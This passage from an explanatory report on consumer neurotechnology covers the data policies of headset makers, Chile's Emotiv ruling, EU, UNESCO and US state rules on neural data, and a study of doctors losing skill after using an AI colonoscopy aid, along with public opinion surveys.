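| Any mention of neural data | 13 |
| A statement that the company may share personal information with third parties | 20 |
| A suggestion that the company sells data | 2 |
| A statement that it does not sell data | 4 |
| A right to withdraw consent, at least in some circumstances | 16 |
| A right to delete data | 14 |
| Both of these rights | 12 |

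Some companies offer these rights only to people in certain places, such as the European Union.

In their review, Genser and colleagues conclude that 29 of the 30 companies "can and may" transfer data to third parties. This is higher than the figure in the table because it includes nine companies whose position was unclear, eight of which had published policies only for their websites. The safer figure is 20, and many of those companies share data with contractors that help run the service. They also report that 60 per cent of the companies tell customers nothing about neural data, a figure other writers have repeated, but their own count is 17 out of 30, or 57 per cent.

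The review finds that 29 companies appear to have access to customers' neural data without meaningful limits. The exception is g.tec medical engineering, which said by email that recordings from its Unicorn headset go only to the customer's own computer. But the review also describes the FocusCalm headband, which should count as another exception if, as its maker BrainCo promises, EEG data stays on the user's phone and the app erases it after each session.

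The figures may also be too reassuring because a promise about "personal information" may not cover brain recordings. Emotiv told customers that EEG data isn't personal information because it can't identify anyone by itself. Healium, another company in the review, said the opposite about its own EEG data. OpenBCI reserved the right to disclose information that doesn't identify the customer "without restriction". A customer could therefore delete their name and address while the company kept years of their brain recordings. Genser and colleagues expect companies will eventually be able to link such recordings to individuals as databases grow and decoding improves.

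The Neurorights Foundation has an interest in the results. Its medical director, Sean Pauzauskie, led the passage of Colorado's neural data law and helped draft a federal bill, according to CBS News' *What's the age of your brain?* So the way the review interprets silence is worth checking, but the basic counts are fairly easy to verify because the coders recorded the wording behind each decision.

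A company's data policy doesn't establish what the company does. It may reserve the right to sell data without ever selling any, or promise deletion and fail to carry it out. Researchers could test some of this by recording what a headset transmits, or by asking for deletion and then requesting a copy of whatever remains, and a regulator could inspect the servers. The handling of data can also vary with the customer. An investor in BrainCo gave 50 of its headbands to a Chinese primary school, which reportedly used them to monitor pupils' concentration. The data went to the company's server and the teacher, but not to the parents. BrainCo said the system was for training concentration, and the school suspended the programme after a video report about it drew more than a million views.

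Newer studies of the market address different questions. CFG's *Promise and peril* examines the marketing claims, scientific evidence and regulatory status of nearly 160 consumer companies, but not their data policies. Open Knowledge Foundation's *The neurotech booth at RightsCon that never happened* (2026), an informal look at devices on sale, finds ambiguous policies and companies that reserve the right to reuse recordings, but gives no counts. The 2024 figures remain useful as a record of that time, though some of the companies have probably changed their policies since.

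### Girardi's headset

A 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution requires the state to give special protection to brain activity and whatever can be learned from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator, bought an Emotiv Insight headset to test the new provision and sued the company in April 2022. According to OlarteMoure's *Historic data protection ruling*, he alleged that Emotiv hadn't obtained informed consent, didn't let users delete their data and hadn't taken proper care of it.

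The headset sent Girardi's recordings to Emotiv's cloud, where the company could use them for "scientific and historical research purposes". Girardi said he had never given permission for that. BusinessLIVE's *Hands off my brainwaves* (2023) reports that Emotiv told the court its users sign consent forms and that it would anonymise the data before any research. Users could also opt out of sharing.

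Both sides could be describing the same events accurately. People sign a form to start using the headset, and their recordings then go into research unless they find the setting that prevents it. Emotiv treated this as permission, while Girardi thought he had to agree to the research itself. A separate question about research, with "no" preselected, would have avoided most of the dispute, but it would probably have given Emotiv far fewer recordings.

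Anonymisation doesn't fully answer his complaint either. In the policy that Genser and colleagues examined, Emotiv said it would retain "pseudonymized or aggregated" EEG data after a customer closed their account. Pseudonymised data replaces a name with a code, so anyone with the key can link the data back to the person. Fully anonymous data is safer in that respect, but the company then can't find one person's recordings to delete them. So a customer who wants the right to change their mind needs the company to keep some link between them and their data.

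In August 2023, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to mental integrity and privacy by storing his brain data, and ordered the company to delete it. Girardi's lawyer said the ruling didn't stop Emotiv from doing business in Chile. In 2024, the country's public health authority concluded that the headset fell outside the ordinary rules for medical devices, according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*.

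The case clearly illustrates disputed consent but is weak evidence of exploitation, because Girardi didn't have to show that Emotiv had profited from his recordings or that the headset had harmed him. He was also an unusual customer, because he bought the device to challenge its terms. Research on ordinary buyers is needed to learn what they think they have agreed to.

### What the rules forbid

Most current rules deal with reading. Fewer deal with writing, and those that do are often hard to enforce.

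| Rule | Position in October 2026 | Reading or writing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on inferring emotions | Applies in workplaces and education | Reading |
| EU AI Act, bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability | Apply generally | Writing |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Adopted in November 2025, not legally binding | Both |
| Colorado privacy law | In force since August 2024 | Reading |
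| Vermont H. 814 | Signed, with no means of enforcement | Both |
| California AB 1883 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Reading |
| Delaware HB 380 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Reading |
| US federal MIND Act | A bill that would order a study | Mainly reading |

#### Europe and UNESCO

The European Union's AI Act (2024) forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions from bodily data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The hypothetical tutoring program that estimated frustration from a wristband would probably be illegal in a European school. A program that estimated "engagement" is harder to classify, since engagement isn't clearly an emotion. The Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so an employer could still use a drowsiness monitor. An app that reads its owner's mood at home falls outside the ban and only has to meet the Act's other requirements. Even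 at work, the ban might not cover a hidden probe that inferred an intention to resign instead of an emotion.

The Act's ban on manipulation covers writing to the body or brain. It prohibits subliminal, purposely manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to the preamble, brain–machine interfaces could make such techniques easier to use. A related ban protects people whose age, disability, or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. That ban is close to what philosophers mean by exploitation, but it also requires a distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

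These conditions leave out one of the main ways a bodily loop could become unfair. If the operator of the stress device raises the fee after customers have come to depend on the device, they still understand the new price, so the operator hasn't distorted their decision to pay it. The ban on manipulation might apply if the operator created the dependence on purpose and concealed it, but probably not if the dependence was an unforeseen side effect.

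UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology is broader. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) describes neurotechnology as devices that measure, analyse or influence the nervous system, so the Recommendation covers both halves of a closed loop. It also highlights the risk of products that influence behaviour or foster dependency, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*, and urges governments to regulate accordingly. But it isn't legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, so a wearer harmed by a headband would still have to rely on national law.

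#### The United States

Colorado passed the first American state law on neural data in 2024. Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* explains that the law treats information from the central or peripheral nervous system as sensitive only if somebody uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. A company whose headband estimates stress but never tries to recognise anyone could argue that the law doesn't apply, which is a large gap in a law meant to protect emotions and thoughts.

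Vermont's law comes closest to covering a closed loop. It recognises a right to protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity, and a right to change one's mind about neurotechnology. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't explain how people can use these rights or what companies must do, and it provides no way to enforce them.

California's AB 1883, signed on 30 September 2026, is narrower and firmer. From January 2027, employers may not use AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotional states or collect their neural data. Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026) lists exceptions for safety and for some federal work, but none for workers who agree to the monitoring. Leaving out a consent exception makes sense if workers can't easily refuse their employer. A headband that warns a miner who is falling asleep should be legal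 under the safety exception, but using brain data to compare office layouts, as JLL did, would be hard to justify as safety. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation. If each monitored worker counted as one violation, an employer monitoring 200 workers would face at most $100,000, which a large company might be willing to pay.

Delaware's new law also starts in January 2027. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) reports that companies will need consent to process neural data, and that the processing must be reasonably necessary and proportionate. They may sell the data only if the sale is strictly necessary to provide something the customer requested. Farahany points out that a ban on sales makes little difference to a company as large as Meta, which could keep the data and use it for its own advertising. A necessity requirement is more useful against such use, because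 a company would struggle to argue that helping someone sleep requires targeted advertising.

Three Democratic US senators introduced the *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025*, or MIND Act, in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to study how existing law governs neural data and where it falls short. Under the bill, the White House science office would also issue guidance on how federal agencies use neurotechnology, according to Inside Privacy. The bill hadn't advanced by May 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine doubted that it would in an election year. Even if Congress passed it, companies would have no new duties until someone acted on the study.

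### Whether ordinary law is enough

Much of general privacy and consumer law applies to neural data, and special rules would be unnecessary if that law already protected people. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, notes that the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, and that its rule on reporting breaches of health data probably applies too. National Law Review's *Adding to the Count* (2026) counts 24 states with general consumer privacy laws. A special category for neural data also creates awkward boundaries. A company can infer stress from EEG, pulse or typing, and it seems odd to protect people only when the company uses EEG if the inferences are equally accurate.

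Existing privacy protection is patchy. The FTC Act doesn't give people a right to see or delete their data, and the federal health privacy law doesn't cover a company that sells headbands directly to consumers with no hospital or insurer involved. The four newest state laws don't cover people as employees. But a good general privacy law could close these gaps without mentioning the brain.

*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a security review, reports a more fundamental argument that consent and transparency can't work for neural data. Users can't anticipate everything a company might infer from a recording, they can't undo a leak, and closed-loop systems erase the boundary between trading in data and trading in thought. The first two problems also apply to DNA data, so they support strict protection for sensitive data in general. The third differs because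 it concerns what the device does to the person.

Suppose a pair of earbuds processes every brain signal on the device, erases the recording by morning and sends nothing to anyone. Its maker would satisfy a very strict privacy law, but could still have tuned the sounds so that wearers sleep badly on nights without them. Consumer law could reach this case, because the FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. But somebody would have to notice the injury first, and a customer who sleeps badly without the earbuds may conclude that they work. Ordinary law therefore seems adequate in principle for reading brain signals, if legislators extend it to everyone, but it is much less adequate for writing to the brain, where the important facts are the state the device aims to produce and what happens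 to people who stop using it.

One proposal would regulate the target state directly by making operators fiduciaries, who would owe users the kind of duty of loyalty that a doctor or lawyer owes. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed this for digital companies in general. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that such a duty would raise questions about sleep devices that no current user agreement addresses. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that companies would face irreconcilable duties to users and shareholders. This objection is serious for a company that makes money from its users' attention or data but weaker for one that relies on fees from satisfied customers, so a duty of loyalty might push makers of bodily loops towards charging for the device. Katharina Pistor instead proposes that the people who produce data should jointly own the resulting collections, which would give wearers some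 of the bargaining power they lack as individuals.

### Doctors who lost an AI assistant for the day

Rules about consent and data don't settle whether people become less capable when they rely on a machine. Some of the best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI system analyzed the same video the doctor was watching and marked possible growths on the screen. It influenced the doctor only through ordinary sight and took no readings from the doctor's body.

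Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after. They counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

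The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. This would mean about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000 (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 105). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall isn't simply due to beginners who never learned the skill.

The comparison is similar to the test of leaving without loss because it measures performance without the machine before and after a period of using it. But it wasn't a randomised trial of exposure to AI. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier and more tired. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they couldn't rule out the effects of other changes in those months. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline continued or whether the doctors would have recovered after a few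 weeks without the system.

The result makes it plausible that a bodily loop could make people lose a skill, such as noticing their own fatigue, but it doesn't show that it would. People can also learn from a device. Rita Leggett could still recognise her own warning signs after losing her implant. One difference may be that she had to act on her device's warnings herself, so she had a reason to learn what an approaching seizure felt like. Researchers could test this by measuring how well wearers judge their own stress or tiredness before, during and after using a device.

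### What the public thinks

The Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reports a November 2021 survey of 10,260 American adults, drawn from a panel recruited to represent the whole country. Pew asked them about computer chip implants in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Fifty-six per cent said widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13 per cent said it would be a good idea, and 31 per cent weren't sure. Seventy-eight per cent said they wouldn't want such an implant themselves, and 20 per cent said they would.

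More people wanted the implant than thought it would be good for society, so at least 7 per cent of the sample must have wanted one without calling its widespread use a good idea. They may have been unsure about its effect on society, wanted an advantage over other people, or feared falling behind if others had implants. If that fear is common, buying a device would be poor evidence that the buyer welcomes its widespread use.

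Support also depended heavily on the implant's purpose. When Pew asked about implants that would let people with paralysis move more, 77 per cent were in favour. People who reject an implant for healthy users may therefore object to enhancement rather than to electrodes in the brain.

Pew carried out the survey nearly five years ago, before the release of ChatGPT and before Neuralink put its first implant in a person, so opinions may have changed. Pew also asked about a device that worked as described, and when it asked whether the idea would be good or bad for society, it didn't specify who would receive the recordings or choose the target state. Someone who approves of faster thinking might object to an implant that sends an advertiser data on their reactions. A better survey would keep the device the same and vary only who operates it, how the data is used and how hard it is to stop using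 it.

A perfect survey could show legislators which uses people would accept and which rules they would support. It still couldn't establish whether an implant improves lives, because most of the people answering have never had one. A majority also can't consent on behalf of an individual, so even if 90 per cent of people were happy to share their brain data, a company would still have to ask the other 10 per cent.
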